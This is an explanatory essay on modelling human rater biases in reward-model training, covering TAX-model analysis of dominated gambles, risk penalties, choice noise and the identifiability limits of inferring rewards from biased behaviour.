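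The top row of the table suggests that the improvement in this experiment came from the judge. With one label for each answer, the simulated raters provide no information about which is correct. The variable β still raised accuracy to 82.7%, almost exactly the judge's own accuracy, and adding more biased labels only reduced it. Horter and colleagues did not test the obvious alternative of training on the judge's verdicts alone. Real raters would be more useful than these simulated ones because they would also judge many pairs in which no known bias is at work.

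The judge also needed some correct answers. The researchers used 20 labelled examples of each bias to find cases where the judge systematically pointed to the wrong answer, and reversed its scores for those. They also chose the values of k and θ that best separated correct answers from biased ones. Developers can label correct answers for probability puzzles, or for lotteries in which one option dominates, but this is much harder for questions of tone or tact, where no correct answers have been established.

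Horter and colleagues recognise that letting a language model overrule people's stated preferences risks paternalism, but say they do so only where long-running psychological experiments have shown that people choose less rationally. This is a fair defence of correcting choices of G−. It would not justify correcting people who choose a dominated lottery to avoid regret, or everyone who pays little for an uncertain gift card, because researchers still disagree about whether these choices are mistakes.

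### How far β has to fall

Lowering β for biased choices doesn't guarantee that the reward model will rank the two answers correctly. Suppose three raters choose the biased answer and one chooses the sound one. Let g be the sound answer's reward minus the biased answer's, and let β_s and β_b be the values of β for the sound and biased choices. The loss for this pair is

L(g) = −log σ(β_s · g) − 3 · log σ(−β_b · g)

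At g = 0, the slope of this function is (3β_b − β_s) / 2. The function is convex, meaning it has a single lowest point, and that point lies at a positive g only if the slope at zero is negative. The reward model therefore ranks the sound answer higher only if

β_s > 3 · β_b

The ratio of β for sound choices to β for biased choices must exceed the ratio of biased to sound choices. If 68 people in 100 choose wrongly, as with G− in combined form, β must be more than 2.1 times as high for the sound choices. If 95 in 100 do, it must be more than 19 times as high.

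Horter and colleagues' settings easily meet the condition when the judge is confident. If D is 0.3 for the sound choice and 0.5 for the biased ones, the ratio is about 20 and the fitted gap favours the sound answer by 2.6. If the scores are 0.38 and 0.42, the judge still ranks the choices correctly, but the ratio is only 1.8 and the biased answer gets the higher fitted reward. The biased answer also gets the higher reward if the scores are 0.05 and 0.25, because both are far enough below the threshold to leave β close to 1.

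This makes one of the paper's tests less reassuring. The researchers added noise to the judge's scores until the judge was right only 57% of the time, and found that β still moved in the right direction on average. But they did not train new models with the noisy scores, and a small average advantage may not overturn a three-to-one majority.

The formula also explains why a low fixed β didn't help. If all the choices on a pair share the same β, the best-fitting gap is the log-odds of the choices divided by β. When 68% choose G−, its advantage is 0.75 at β = 1 and 7.5 at β = 0.1. A low β means that raters barely respond to differences in reward, so even a modest majority implies a large difference. In practice, training usually stops before the gap grows that large, and a low β mostly slows learning from the pair. The ranking doesn't change in either case.

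If every rater chooses the biased answer, no positive β can reverse the ranking, because each rater's loss, −log σ(−β_b · g), keeps falling as the biased answer's reward rises. Setting β to zero removes the pair from the data, so the model ranks the two answers using what it learned from other pairs. This can correct the ranking if raters resist the same bias in other pairs, because the same network scores every answer.

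To learn the opposite of what everyone chose, the model needs to treat a choice as possible evidence for the rejected option. Xu, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *When Human Preferences Flip*, add to the Bradley-Terry model a probability that a label has been flipped, which varies from one comparison to the next. If ε is that probability, the chance that a rater picks the biased answer becomes

(1 − ε) · σ(−g) + ε · σ(g)

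When ε is above 0.5, this rises with g, so each choice of the biased answer counts in favour of the sound one. But the same unanimous choices fit equally well if ε is near zero and everyone really prefers the answer they chose. The developer therefore needs evidence from outside that pair to decide which explanation is right.

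## Writing the bias into the model of choice

One source of outside evidence is a theory of the error that also predicts what people choose on other pairs. With such a theory, the developer can model the rater in two parts, a reward and a bias model. The reward gives each outcome a utility that rises with money and values a lottery by its average utility, so it never ranks a dominated lottery above the one that dominates it. The bias model describes how the rater distorts that calculation for a particular display. Training fits both parts together, because only the combination predicts choices. Afterwards the developer discards the bias model and trains the AI system on the reward.

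Unlike a filter, this approach keeps every choice of G− at full weight. Each one counts as evidence of how a person who prefers more money chooses when the branches are combined.

### How the TAX model values G+ and G−

Birnbaum's TAX model is the natural candidate for hidden dominance, since he used it to design the recipe. It values a gamble as a weighted average of its prizes' utilities, with weights that depend on how the description lists the branches. Birnbaum and Navarrete give the calculation, with parameters that already accounted for a range of earlier findings:

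1. Each branch starts with a weight of p^0.7, where p is its probability. This favours small branches, since 0.05 becomes 0.123 while 0.90 becomes only 0.929.
2. Each branch passes a fraction 1/(n + 1) of its starting weight to every branch with a lower prize, where n is the number of branches. With three branches, the top one gives a quarter of its weight to each of the other two and keeps half.
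3. Dividing by the total makes the weights add up to 100%.

| Branch | Starting weight | After transfers | Share of total |
|---|---|---|---|
| G+: $96 (0.90) | 0.929 | 0.464 | 39.5% |
| G+: $14 (0.05) | 0.123 | 0.324 | 27.6% |
| G+: $12 (0.05) | 0.123 | 0.386 | 32.8% |
| G−: $96 (0.85) | 0.892 | 0.446 | 36.7% |
| G−: $90 (0.05) | 0.123 | 0.315 | 25.9% |
| G−: $12 (0.10) | 0.200 | 0.453 | 37.3% |

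The two small prizes in G+ have a combined 10% chance but receive 60% of the weight. The small prize in G− also has a 10% chance but receives 37% of the weight. If utility equals money, G+ is worth $45.80 and G− is worth $63.10, so the model predicts that people will choose G−, the dominated gamble.

In split form there are four branches, and each passes a fifth of its weight to every branch below it. Birnbaum reports the resulting values, which reverse the ranking without any change in the parameters:

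| | Combined form | Split form |
|---|---|---|
| G+ | $45.80 | $53.10 |
| G− | $63.10 | $51.40 |

The reversal does not depend on the particular numbers. In split form, each branch of G+ has the same probability and rank as the matching branch of G−, so the two gambles have identical weights and the one with the higher prizes must have the higher value.

TAX also predicts errors on pairs that a dominance filter would leave alone. Take two choices, neither of which includes a dominated option:

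| | Safer gamble | Riskier gamble |
|---|---|---|
| Choice 1 | 80% $108, 10% $44, 10% $40 | 80% $108, 10% $98, 10% $10 |
| Choice 2 | 80% $98, 20% $40 | 90% $98, 10% $10 |

Under cumulative prospect theory, anyone who takes the riskier gamble in choice 1 should also take it in choice 2, because the changes only make the safer gamble worse relative to the riskier one. TAX predicts a switch from the riskier gamble to the safer one. Under TAX, the riskier gamble is worth almost $5 more than the safer one in choice 1, but almost $10 less in choice 2, where merging branches has helped the safer gamble and hurt the riskier one. Birnbaum ran 48 tests of this property and a related one, and people violated them in 47. When Birnbaum and Navarrete fitted both theories to each student separately, TAX fitted most students better with the same number of parameters.

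A bias model that predicts the choice of G− can still get other choices wrong. The RAM model, an earlier relative of TAX, makes the same prediction about G+ and G−, but it multiplies the weights of the lowest, middle and highest branches by 3, 2 and 1 instead of transferring weight. Suppose we worsen G− by moving most of its chance of $96 to $90, leaving a 15% chance of $96, a 75% chance of $90 and a 10% chance of $12. In an *Erratum* to one of his papers, Birnbaum points out that RAM values this worse gamble above G−, while TAX with its usual parameters does not. A developer who had chosen RAM would treat people's correct choices on such a pair as errors.

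### Recovering the reward

The training program fits the utilities, the exponent, the transfer and β together, using the TAX value of each gamble as displayed in place of its reward:

P(A over B) = σ(β · (TAX(A) − TAX(B)))

The developer then keeps the utilities, throws away the rest, and ranks gambles by expected utility.

If utility equals money, the reward for G+ is 40 cents higher than for G−, however the assistant describes them. The earlier fit, which had no bias model, could explain the choices of G− only by assigning £12 a higher utility than £14, or £90 a higher utility than £96. With the bias model, the weights explain those choices, so utility can rise with money.

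A serious side effect of discarding all the weights is that it can remove ordinary caution. TAX values an even chance of $100 or nothing at $33, because it gives the worse branch two-thirds of the weight. It therefore predicts that people will take a sure $45 over the gamble, as many cautious people would. But if utility equals money, all of that caution is in the weights. Once the developer discards them, the reward values the gamble at $50 and the assistant recommends it over the $45. The developer has then treated an ordinary preference for safety as an error, even though taking the $45 doesn't violate dominance.

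A developer could avoid this by removing only the effect of how a gamble is described. Suppose the program rewrites every gamble as 20 equally likely tickets, ordered from best to worst, before applying TAX. The starting weights are then equal, and after the transfers the best ticket has a weight of 1/210, the next 2/210, and so on up to 20/210 for the worst. G+ is then worth $80.58 and G− $79.89. Dominance now holds for every pair that can be written this way, because the dominant gamble pays at least as much on each ticket and the weights are the same for both gambles.

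The caution also remains, but its strength depends on the number of tickets. An even chance of $100 or nothing is worth $33 with two tickets and $26 with 20. The developer still has to decide which description best reflects how raters feel about risk, and can't determine that from choices about dominated gambles.

### Adding a penalty for risk

TAX cannot explain the uncertainty effect, because it values a gamble at a weighted average of its outcomes and so satisfies internality. It values an even chance of a $50 or a $100 gift card at $66.67 if the cards are worth their face value. Moving more weight to the worse card can lower this towards $50 but never below it.

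To value a gamble below its worst prize, the bias model has to subtract something for the presence of risk. *The Utility of Gambling Reconsidered* (Diecidue, Schmidt and Wakker, 2004) sets out such a model. A person values a sure outcome x at v(x), but values a gamble at the average of a different utility, u(x), over its prizes. The difference is a penalty for risk if u is lower than v, while a higher u means the person enjoys gambling.

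Diecidue and colleagues prove that any such difference leads to violations of dominance, provided the person prefers more to less. Suppose a person values any gamble at $5 less than its expected value. A gamble with a 99% chance of $50 and a 1% chance of $100 has an expected value of $50.50, so they value it at $45.50 and prefer a sure $50, even though the gamble can't pay less than that. A smaller reduction has the same effect if the chance of the better prize is small enough.

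Enjoying gambling produces the opposite violation. Diecidue and colleagues observe that roulette players sometimes bet the same amount on odd and on even. They break even unless the ball lands on zero, when they lose both bets, so they can never come out ahead. If the thrill is worth $1 and each bet is $5, the pair of bets is worth $1 − $10/37, or about 73 cents, so the player prefers it to not betting.

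A penalty can also explain choices that involve no dominated option. In their version of the Allais paradox, setting u 5% lower than v is enough to make a person take $1 million for certain in the first choice and the 10% chance of $5 million in the second. Simonsohn's direct risk aversion is a much larger penalty. If people price a lottery at 66% of its worse prize, and the better prize is worth twice as much to them, the penalty removes 56% of the lottery's average value.

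The model has two weaknesses as an account of the experiments. It applies expected utility to any two risky gambles, so it predicts that people choose G+ over G− in both forms, and a developer would also need TAX to predict choices of G−. It also applies the full penalty to any risk, however small. The uncertainty effect should therefore be strongest when a lottery almost always pays the $50 certificate, since there is little chance of a better prize to offset the penalty. But Gneezy and colleagues found the effect only near even odds.

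The wording may deserve a penalty of its own. In Yang, Vosgerau and Loewenstein's experiment, the same uncertain item attracted offers $3.84 lower when its name was "lottery ticket" instead of "gift card". A bias model could subtract one amount for risk and another for the label:

value = average utility − c · (1 if risky) − d · (1 if labelled a lottery)

Training can separate c from d only if the label and the risk vary independently. If every risky option is called a "lottery" and every sure option a "gift card", the data determine the sum of the two penalties but not the size of each.

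### Keeping or discarding the penalty

Nobody would argue for keeping TAX's preference for prizes that appear on two lines, but a penalty for risk might reflect something the person cares about. The choice to keep or remove that penalty can reverse the assistant's advice, as the scores from Ahler and Sood's first survey illustrate. On a scale where $25 in cash is zero, the $50 card scored 0.55, and the lottery scored higher when a sentence guaranteed at least $50.

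| What the developer does with the penalty | Score of the lottery | Ranking, best first |
|---|---|---|
| Keeps all of it | −0.47 | $50 card, $25 in cash, lottery |
| Keeps what remains after the guarantee | 0.21 | $50 card, lottery, $25 in cash |
| Discards all of it | Above 0.55 | Lottery, $50 card, $25 in cash |

The last row follows because the lottery's average utility must exceed that of the $50 card if people value the $100 card more.

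The developer has good reason to discard the part of the penalty that the guarantee removed, since the extra sentence changed only what people understood about the offer. The rest may be due to chance, but if it is real, the developer needs to know what it represents.

Diecidue and colleagues describe cases in which the penalty reflects a real burden. A person may be able to collect a sure payment at once but have to sign a contract for a risky one. They may be unable to use a prize until they know what it is, or may prefer to settle their plans and stop thinking about small possible gains. The reward should count the contract or the wait as part of the outcome rather than penalize risk in general, because an assistant that handles the paperwork or resolves the lottery immediately removes the burden.

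Keeping a general penalty also builds the dominance violation into the reward. The assistant would turn down gambles that can only pay more than the sure alternative, even for users who would accept them. Diecidue and colleagues think people usually follow dominance when it is clear, and apply the penalty only when it isn't. Someone might then prefer a sure $50 to gamble Q and Q to gamble P, but choose P over the sure $50 because P plainly can't pay less. These choices form a cycle, so no single set of scores can reproduce them. A reward with the penalty would rank the sure $50 above P, contradicting the person's choice in the clearest of the three comparisons.

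### Why one β doesn't fit every pair

So far the bias model describes only which option looks better. It also has to describe how reliably people choose that option, which a constant β does badly. Suppose someone who cares only about the average payout chooses between $45 and $50, and then between $45 and an even chance of $100 or nothing. The reward difference is $5 in both cases, so a model with a constant β predicts the same error rate. But hardly anyone takes $45 over $50 by mistake, while the other choice requires some thought.

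Bliemer, Rose and Chorus (2017), in *Detecting dominance in stated choice data*, show how far off the predictions can be. They asked 360 people to choose between driving routes that differed in time and cost. In one pair, both routes took 15 minutes, but one cost $3 and the other $2. The predicted share choosing the $3 route was 23% using the cost sensitivity the researchers assumed when designing the survey, and 20% using the sensitivity they later estimated from the answers, but only 1.1% of people chose it. Over all the pairs with a dominated route, people chose that route in 75 of about 2,700 cases, or 3%.

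The same problem appears with gambles. Loomes and Sugden (1998), in *Testing Different Stochastic Specifications of Risky Choice*, had people answer each question twice, and found that a model with constant noise predicts more dominance violations than occurred. They also tested a random preference model, in which a person's tastes vary from one choice to the next. The person might be cautious on one occasion and bold on another, but always prefers more money, so this model predicts no violations, although the experiment found a few.

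One remedy is to add a small chance that the person picks at random, which economists call a tremble. If people tremble 6% of the time, they choose the dominated option 3% of the time, whatever the difference in reward. In *A Microeconometric Test of Alternative Stochastic Theories of Risky Choice*, Loomes, Moffatt and Sugden (2002) compared several combinations of choice theories and models of randomness, using data from 92 people who each faced 90 choices. The best-fitting combination used random preferences, a tremble, and a theory in which people can distort probabilities but still respect dominance.

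None of these models can predict that a majority will choose G−. Raising the noise to accommodate the 68% who choose it only makes the models predict far too many errors on obvious pairs.

### Making reliability depend on dominance

Bliemer and colleagues let the scale, which plays the same role as β, vary with how close one option comes to dominating the other. For each option they add up its disadvantages, weighted by how much people care about them, and call the total its regret. Take a route of 10 minutes costing $4 and one of 20 minutes costing $1, with weights of 0.2 per minute and 1.2 per dollar. The faster route costs $3 more, for a regret of 3.6, and the cheaper one takes 10 minutes longer, for a regret of 2.0. The measure M divides the smaller regret by the average of the two, which gives 2.0/2.8, or 0.71. The scale is then

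λ = M^(−g)

where training estimates g along with the weights. A dominant route has no disadvantages, so M is zero and λ would be infinite. In practice a smooth approximation keeps it large but finite. If g is zero, the model reduces to the standard one.

Ignoring these differences distorts the rest of the fit. Bliemer and colleagues simulated people who followed the standard formula except that they always took a dominant route. When about two-thirds of the pairs contained a dominant route, the standard model estimated weights nearly twice as large as the true ones. The implied value of an hour was much less affected, at $10.49 instead of $10. When no pairs contained one, the estimates were close to the true values. A developer who leaves many obvious planted pairs in the training data will similarly overestimate how reliably raters judge difficult pairs.

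The variable scale fitted the real survey better too, but a few answers strongly influenced the estimates. With everyone included, g was 0.055 and the scale for pairs with a dominant route was about 1.4 to 1.5. When Bliemer and colleagues removed the 51 people who had chosen a dominated route at least once, g rose to 0.54 and the scale to between 11 and 27. They still recommend keeping dominated pairs in the data and adjusting the scale, because the errors contain information. In one version of the survey, every pair had a dominant route, and they could estimate the value of time from it only because some people chose the dominated one.

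### Noise that grows with the difficulty of the trade-off

Dominance is one end of a range. Shubatt and Yang (2026), in *Valuations Under Tradeoff Complexity*, measure where a pair of gambles falls on it. In terms of tickets, line up both gambles from best prize to worst and compare them ticket by ticket. The ease of comparing them depends on

|difference in expected utility| / (total advantages of A + total advantages of B)

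where the totals weight each ticket's advantage by its probability. For $45 against an even chance of $100 or nothing, the gamble is $55 ahead on half the tickets and $45 behind on the other half. The ratio is 5/50, or 0.1, so the comparison is hard. For $20 against the same gamble it is 30/50, or 0.6. If one gamble dominates, all the advantages are on one side and the ratio is 1.

The measure depends on the pair, and there is evidence that noise does too. Butler, Isoni and Loomes (2012), in *Testing the 'standard' model of stochastic choice under risk*, asked 138 students to compare each of two kinds of bet with the same set of alternatives. One bet offered a good chance of £10 and the other a 25% chance of £40. Choices about the £10 bet seemed less noisy when the alternatives were sure amounts of money, but choices about the £40 bet seemed less noisy when the alternatives were small chances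 of winning £60. A model that gives each bet a fixed amount of noise cannot produce both results.

In Shubatt and Yang's model, difficulty also biases the prices people put on gambles. A person who can't tell how a gamble compares with a range of prices tends to choose one near the middle of that range. For example, a 2% chance of $30 and a 20% chance of $3 have the same average payout. Suppose people value each gamble by naming the prize that would make a 20% chance of winning equally good. The answer is obviously $3 for the second gamble but could be anything up to $30 for the first, so people tend to name too large a prize for the first, which makes it look better. If they instead name the chance of winning $30 that would be equally good, the answer for the first gamble is obviously 2%, and people overvalue the second.

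Shubatt and Yang tested this on 252 people from Prolific and filled in the obvious answers themselves. For this pair, 63% of people reversed their ranking in the predicted direction. Averaging more prices of the same kind would not remove this bias. Shubatt and Yang recommend comparing valuations only when the trade-offs are equally difficult, because the distortion is then the same for both. A developer who trains a reward model on prices or scores could apply the same rule.

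Shubatt and Yang's model explains neither of the puzzling violations. It assumes people recognise dominance perfectly, so they never price a gamble below its worst prize. It also rates G+ and G− as the easiest possible comparison, because the ratio is 1. Bliemer and colleagues' scale has the same problem if the developer calculates dominance from the true probabilities, because raising the scale then increases the predicted probability that people choose G+. Reliability has to depend on whether raters can see the dominance, as they can in the split form but not in the combined one.

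### Fitting bias and noise together

The two displays of G+ and G− show why the developer needs both parts. With its usual parameters, TAX values G− $17.30 above G+ in combined form, and G+ $1.70 above G− in split form. In Quispe-Torreblanca, Stewart and Birnbaum's experiment, 68% chose G− in combined form and 82% chose G+ in split form. Matching the first figure takes a β of about 0.04 per unit of money, and matching the second takes about 0.90, roughly 20 times as high. If the developer uses the lower β for both, the model predicts the right majority in split form but puts it at only 52% instead of 82%. Letting β rise when the branches visibly line up could close this gap.

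A developer could also fit both percentages exactly with a constant β, by setting the exponent to 1, cutting the transfer to under 4% of its usual size and raising β to 3.4. But this version implies that 97% of people would choose the higher-valued of any two gambles whose TAX values differ by $1. It also values an even chance of $100 or nothing at $49 instead of $33, which makes the same raters look almost indifferent to risk. The developer can't tell which version is right from the choices between G+ and G− alone. That requires choices on many other pairs, including ones with no dominated option, and even then more than one combination of reward and bias may fit.

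## Learning the bias from data, and why assumptions are needed

Birnbaum could write down the TAX model because psychologists had studied choices between gambles for decades. Most other judgments have no theory that precise, so a developer might hope to learn the bias from the choices. Researchers in inverse reinforcement learning have tried to do this for over a decade. They infer a reward from behaviour, typically a sequence of actions such as a driver's route, whereas a reward model usually learns from choices between two options. Both approaches have much the same standard assumption, that people act in line with their reward apart from random error.

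### Searching a list of known biases

Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2015), in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, allowed for people who are impatient or have false beliefs. In one example, a character sets out for a vegetarian café but goes into a doughnut shop on the way. Impatience can explain this if people divide the value of anything d steps away by 1 + kd, where k measures how impatient they are. With k = 1 and one-day steps, $100 today is worth more than $110 tomorrow (100 against 55), but $110 in 31 days is worth more than $100 in 30 days (3.44 against 3.23). A person can therefore sincerely plan to eat at the café and change their mind when the doughnuts are close.

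The program tries many combinations of tastes, beliefs, impatience and random error, and calculates how probable the observed walks are under each. In one test, a character went to the doughnut shop twice and the café once, taking a long detour around the doughnuts on the way to the café. The program gave a 59% probability that the character preferred the café. When impatience was left out of the model, it inferred a preference for doughnuts. Of 50 people shown the same walks, 54% thought the character preferred the café.

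This is weak support, since 54% is barely a majority and people's guesses about a fictional character are a poor substitute for someone's known preferences. The method can also go wrong if the real error isn't on the list. *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (Shah, Gundotra and colleagues, 2019) describes a student who starts a paper a month before the deadline, expecting it to take two weeks, but misses the deadline because they underestimated the work. A program that can explain errors only by impatience might conclude that the student enjoys writing through the night.

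### Many explanations for the same choices

A program that drops the list and learns any decision procedure that fits cannot work out a person's reward without further assumptions. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) prove this in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*. They describe a person as a reward combined with a planner, which is a rule that turns a reward into behaviour. For any behaviour and any reward, some planner produces that behaviour from that reward. One such planner ignores the reward and always produces the same behaviour. Watching the person for longer doesn't help, because such a planner exists for any amount of behaviour.

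The choices between G+ and G− show the problem. Most people choose G−, the dominated gamble, in combined form and G+ in split form. At least four accounts fit these choices equally well:

| Account of the rater | Reward | Decision procedure | What an assistant would recommend |
|---|---|---|---|
| Likes money but is biased | Rises with money | Weighs the branches as listed | G+ |
| Dislikes money and is perverse | Falls as money rises | Reverses the reward, then chooses like the biased rater | G− |
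| Is rational and cares about the description | A separate score for each description | Tends to choose the higher score | G+ with the top prize listed twice |
| Wants nothing | Zero for everything | Follows a fixed table of choice probabilities | Nothing in particular |

The second account always fits as well as the first, because two changes of sign cancel out. If V is the value that the biased rater gives a gamble, then

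β · (V(A) − V(B)) = (−β) · ((−V(A)) − (−V(B)))

and both raters choose A with the same probability in every pair.

Scientists often settle such ties by preferring the simplest explanation. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces the reward and the planner. Any pair that fits the behaviour can generate it, so a few more lines of code can turn that pair into an absurd one, such as a perfectly rational planner with a reward of 1 for whatever the person happens to do. The absurd pair is therefore never much longer than the true one. Armstrong and Mindermann also argue, less formally, that the true pair is probably longer, because it must specify how strong each bias is in each situation. Reversing the sign of the reward and having the planner reverse it back leaves the behaviour unchanged and adds almost nothing to the length, so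 simplicity can't distinguish a reward from its opposite.

A preference for simpler explanations would not help a developer pick out the biased rater in the table. The TAX model predicts many choices from a short formula, but the same formula, at the same length, can serve as the rational rater's reward function.

The argument depends on the choice of programming language, because someone could design one in which the true pair is very short, though they would need to know the true pair in advance.

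### Learning from cases where the reward is known

To test what a program can learn with extra assumptions, Shah and colleagues assumed that a person plans the same way in similar tasks, then added one of two further assumptions. In one version, the program was given the person's reward in some tasks, so it could learn from those tasks how the person plans and use that to infer the reward in the rest. In the other, the program was given no rewards, but the researchers assumed that the person was close to a perfect planner.

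They simulated 12 kinds of people moving around a grid in which seven squares carried rewards or penalties. Some were impatient, short-sighted, overconfident or underconfident, and half of the 12 kinds also made random errors. The program received 8,000 examples of behaviour. In the version with known rewards, it learned the planner from 7,000 examples and inferred the rewards in the other 1,000. They then measured how much of the maximum reward a perfect planner would collect if it planned using the inferred reward.

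| What the program assumed | Share of the maximum reward |
|---|---|
| The person plans perfectly | 67.0% |
| The person follows the Boltzmann model | 79.7% |
| The person is close to perfect, with the planner then adjusted to fit | 86.4% |
| The reward is known in 7,000 tasks | 89.5% |
| None of these | 2.6% |

The last row illustrates the impossibility result. A program that learned the reward and the planner together, without a sensible starting point, learned almost nothing useful about the reward.

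Shah and colleagues were cautious about their success because the neural network that learned the planner was inaccurate. For a person who planned perfectly, it reached 87% of the maximum, compared with 98% for an exact planner. They concluded that this loss outweighed the benefit of learning the bias. Their results support that conclusion for people who made no random errors, but for most of those who did, the exact planner performed far worse than the learned one because it assumed almost perfect planning. The network's inaccuracy is also less of a problem for lotteries, since a program can calculate expected utility exactly.

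### Dominance as the missing assumption

Dominance gives a developer something close to Shah and colleagues' known rewards. The developer doesn't know a rater's utility for each prize, but can require the reward for G+ to be higher than the reward for G−, however the gambles are described. This requirement eliminates three of the four accounts in the table, leaving only the biased rater who likes money. The perverse rater's reward ranks G− higher, the rational rater's reward does so when the gambles are described in combined form, and the rater who wants nothing has no ranking.

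The developer can then use planted pairs to measure the bias. Suppose the log-odds of choosing G− in combined form are b − g, where g is the true advantage of G+ in reward and b is how strongly the description pulls people towards G−. In Quispe-Torreblanca, Stewart and Birnbaum's experiment, 68% chose G−, so b − g is 0.75. Dominance requires g to be positive, so b must be greater than 0.75. Finding b exactly requires a display that doesn't pull people towards either option. If the split form is such a display, g is 1.52, because 82% chose G+ there, and b is therefore 2.27.

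The developer can apply this estimate to pairs that have no known answer, such as G+ and the version of G− whose top prize is 10 cents higher. Suppose 68% of raters choose the altered gamble. A standard reward model scores it 0.75 higher than G+, whereas a model with b set to 2.27 scores G+ higher by 1.52.

Dominance is still an assumption about what people want, the kind Armstrong and Mindermann call normative. They use a poker game to show why such assumptions are needed. Alice has a very strong hand, but Bob is betting as if his is even stronger, and she stays in. She may want his money and think the odds favor her, or she may want to flatter him by letting him win and think his confidence means he will. Both explanations fit her choice, though the two rewards are exact opposites. Armstrong and Mindermann note that we could find out which reward she has by watching what she does when she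 knows Bob's cards, but that such judgments already depend on many assumptions about people.

The split form makes the comparison easy, like showing Alice Bob's cards. If people usually choose what they want in easy comparisons, then the fact that most choose G+ in the split form is evidence that they want more money. A perverse rater would break this rule, and we can't rule out perverse raters from the choices alone. But this assumption is much weaker than the standard one, which applies the same rule to every comparison, easy or hard. It also has some independent support, since 90% of Nielsen and Rehbeck's participants endorsed dominance as a rule for their own choices.

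The developer should exclude pairs from the calibration data when regret could justify the dominated choice, because a bias model fitted to those pairs would count regret as an error.

### Setting the outcomes instead of observing them

Recent theoretical work helps explain why planted pairs are more informative than ordinary choices. Biechy, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Observation to Intervention*, study a user who repeatedly chooses between options that either pay off or don't, like slot machines. An observer sees which machine the user picks but not whether it pays. Suppose the user notices every win but mistakes 20% of losses for wins. A machine that pays 50% of the time then seems to pay 60%. An unbiased user whose machine really pays 60% of the time behaves exactly like the biased one, so the observer cannot tell the two users apart, however long they watch.

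A strange choice is hard for the observer to interpret because they don't know the real payoffs. In a planted pair, the developer sets the prizes and probabilities, so unknown payoffs can't explain the choice.

Biechy and colleagues also let the observer intervene by making a machine lose many times in a row. An unbiased user eventually gives up on it. A user who is already confident in the machine and has a strong confirmation bias dismisses the losses and keeps playing. With enough forced losses, the observer can tell these two users apart as reliably as they like. But the intervention has to suit the bias. Forced losses cannot distinguish an unbiased user from one who sees losses accurately but overlooks some wins, because both see the losses the same way.

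### What dominance leaves undecided

Dominance doesn't determine whether ordinary caution, such as preferring a sure $45 to an even chance of $100 or nothing, is a taste or a bias. The caution may come from the rater's utilities or from the rater giving extra weight to bad outcomes.

Choices between many other gambles may show which it is, but they can't show whether to count the weights as part of the reward. The 20-ticket version of TAX never violates dominance, so a developer can treat its extra weight on bad outcomes as either a bias or a preference. Planted pairs identify the part of the model that depends on how the branches are listed, but deciding whether the rest is a bias or a preference takes a further assumption.

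Other mistakes need different assumptions. Someone who thinks a gift-card lottery might pay nothing has a false belief about the offer. *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (2025) lists several methods for modelling people's beliefs, including one that infers mistaken beliefs together with the reward. Marklund and Van Roy (2024), in *Choice Between Partial Trajectories*, develop a related method for raters who compare short clips of behaviour. They assume that a rater scores a clip by

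reward earned during the clip + V(final position)

where V is what the rater believes the future is worth from that position. For example, a chess player may prefer a clip that ends with the capture of the opponent's queen, because they expect it to lead to a win. Fitting both terms lets the program learn that the player wants to win, and put the appeal of the queen into V. The beliefs in V may be false.

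Marklund and Van Roy prove that this recovers the right goals if a reward can express the rater's long-run preferences and the rater judges every clip using one consistent set of beliefs about what happens next. A similar separation might work for a rater who misreads every lottery in the same way. It would not help with G−, because a rater can know every prize and probability and still choose G−.

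### From gambles to written answers

A bias model calibrated on gambles is of limited use in RLHF unless it also applies to written answers. Shah and colleagues give a reason to doubt that it would. Their method depends on people planning in the same way across tasks, which they consider plausible for variations of one task. But they expect biases to differ between kinds of task, because people may use rules of thumb specific to each.

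TAX is hard to apply to an essay because it needs a list of prizes with probabilities, which an essay doesn't have. The closest equivalent to splitting a branch might be presenting one advantage as two bullet points. If raters count points the way they seem to count branches, this should make the answer more popular. A developer could test this by giving raters two versions of an answer that differ only in how they divide the same content. The size of any effect would have to be measured separately, since nothing links it to the 2.27 for G−.

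Nobody appears to have tested whether raters who choose G− are also more easily misled by an answer's length or layout. A correlation would help a developer decide whose judgments to check, but it wouldn't show which answers those raters overvalue or by how much.

Calibrating on the same kind of material is safer. For example, raters could compare correct and incorrect solutions to mathematics problems, with the length of each varied independently. If they choose long incorrect solutions more often than short incorrect ones, the developer can estimate the effect of length and subtract it when both solutions are correct. Even within one set of multiple-choice questions, Horter and colleagues had to calibrate their judge separately for each bias.

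This method works best on questions whose answers a developer can check, such as mathematics problems, but there the developer doesn't need raters to say which solution is correct. Raters matter most for questions of tone, tact or taste, where planted pairs are hard to construct. Applying a correction learned from mathematics to these questions assumes that length misleads raters there too. But a longer letter of condolence may be better because it is longer, and the correction would then remove a real preference.

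### What a good bias model can gain

When the bias model is right, people's errors can reveal more about their values than perfect choices would. Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, simulated a driver merging into traffic, with four possible rewards that differed in how much the driver cared about speed. A driver who planned seven steps ahead behaved much the same under all four, so a program watching the driver learned almost nothing about which reward was the true one. A driver who planned only three steps ahead merged normally under some rewards and swerved off the road to overtake under others, which narrowed the four possibilities to about two. In a separate test with randomly generated tasks, all but one of the types of irrationality they tried could, at the right strength, be more informative than perfect rationality.

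The same is true of dominated gambles. A perfect chooser always takes G+, however much or little they care about the difference between $14 and $90. Under TAX, G− is valued above G+ by a little under a quarter of the difference in value between the large prizes and the small ones, so a rater who cares more about that difference will choose G− more often. If the developer knows the bias and the amount of random error, they can learn something about the rater's utilities from these mistakes that they couldn't learn from correct choices.

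Chan and colleagues found that treating a biased person as merely noisy could give worse results than ignoring their behaviour and keeping the program's initial guess. Modelling the right type of bias often worked better than the Boltzmann model, even when the assumed strength of the bias was wrong. This suggests that a roughly calibrated TAX model may be better than none, though all the people in the study were simulated and most of the tasks were very small.

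### What a wrong bias model can cost

Researchers disagree about how accurate a model of the rater has to be. Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, prove that a tiny error in the model can, in principle, make the inferred reward badly wrong. Their proof constructs a person who behaves as the model predicts except at the actions that appear in the data. The proof requires a continuous range of actions, so it doesn't directly cover choices between two options.

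They also give a more hopeful result. Under certain conditions,

expected squared error in the reward ≤ (2/c) · D

where D measures how far the model's predicted choices, given the true reward, are from the real ones. The constant c measures how sharply the predictions respond to changes in the reward. The main condition is roughly that making an option more rewarding never causes a person who already prefers it to switch away. In simulations, and in a landing game with data from ten people, more accurate models of the player led to more accurate rewards.

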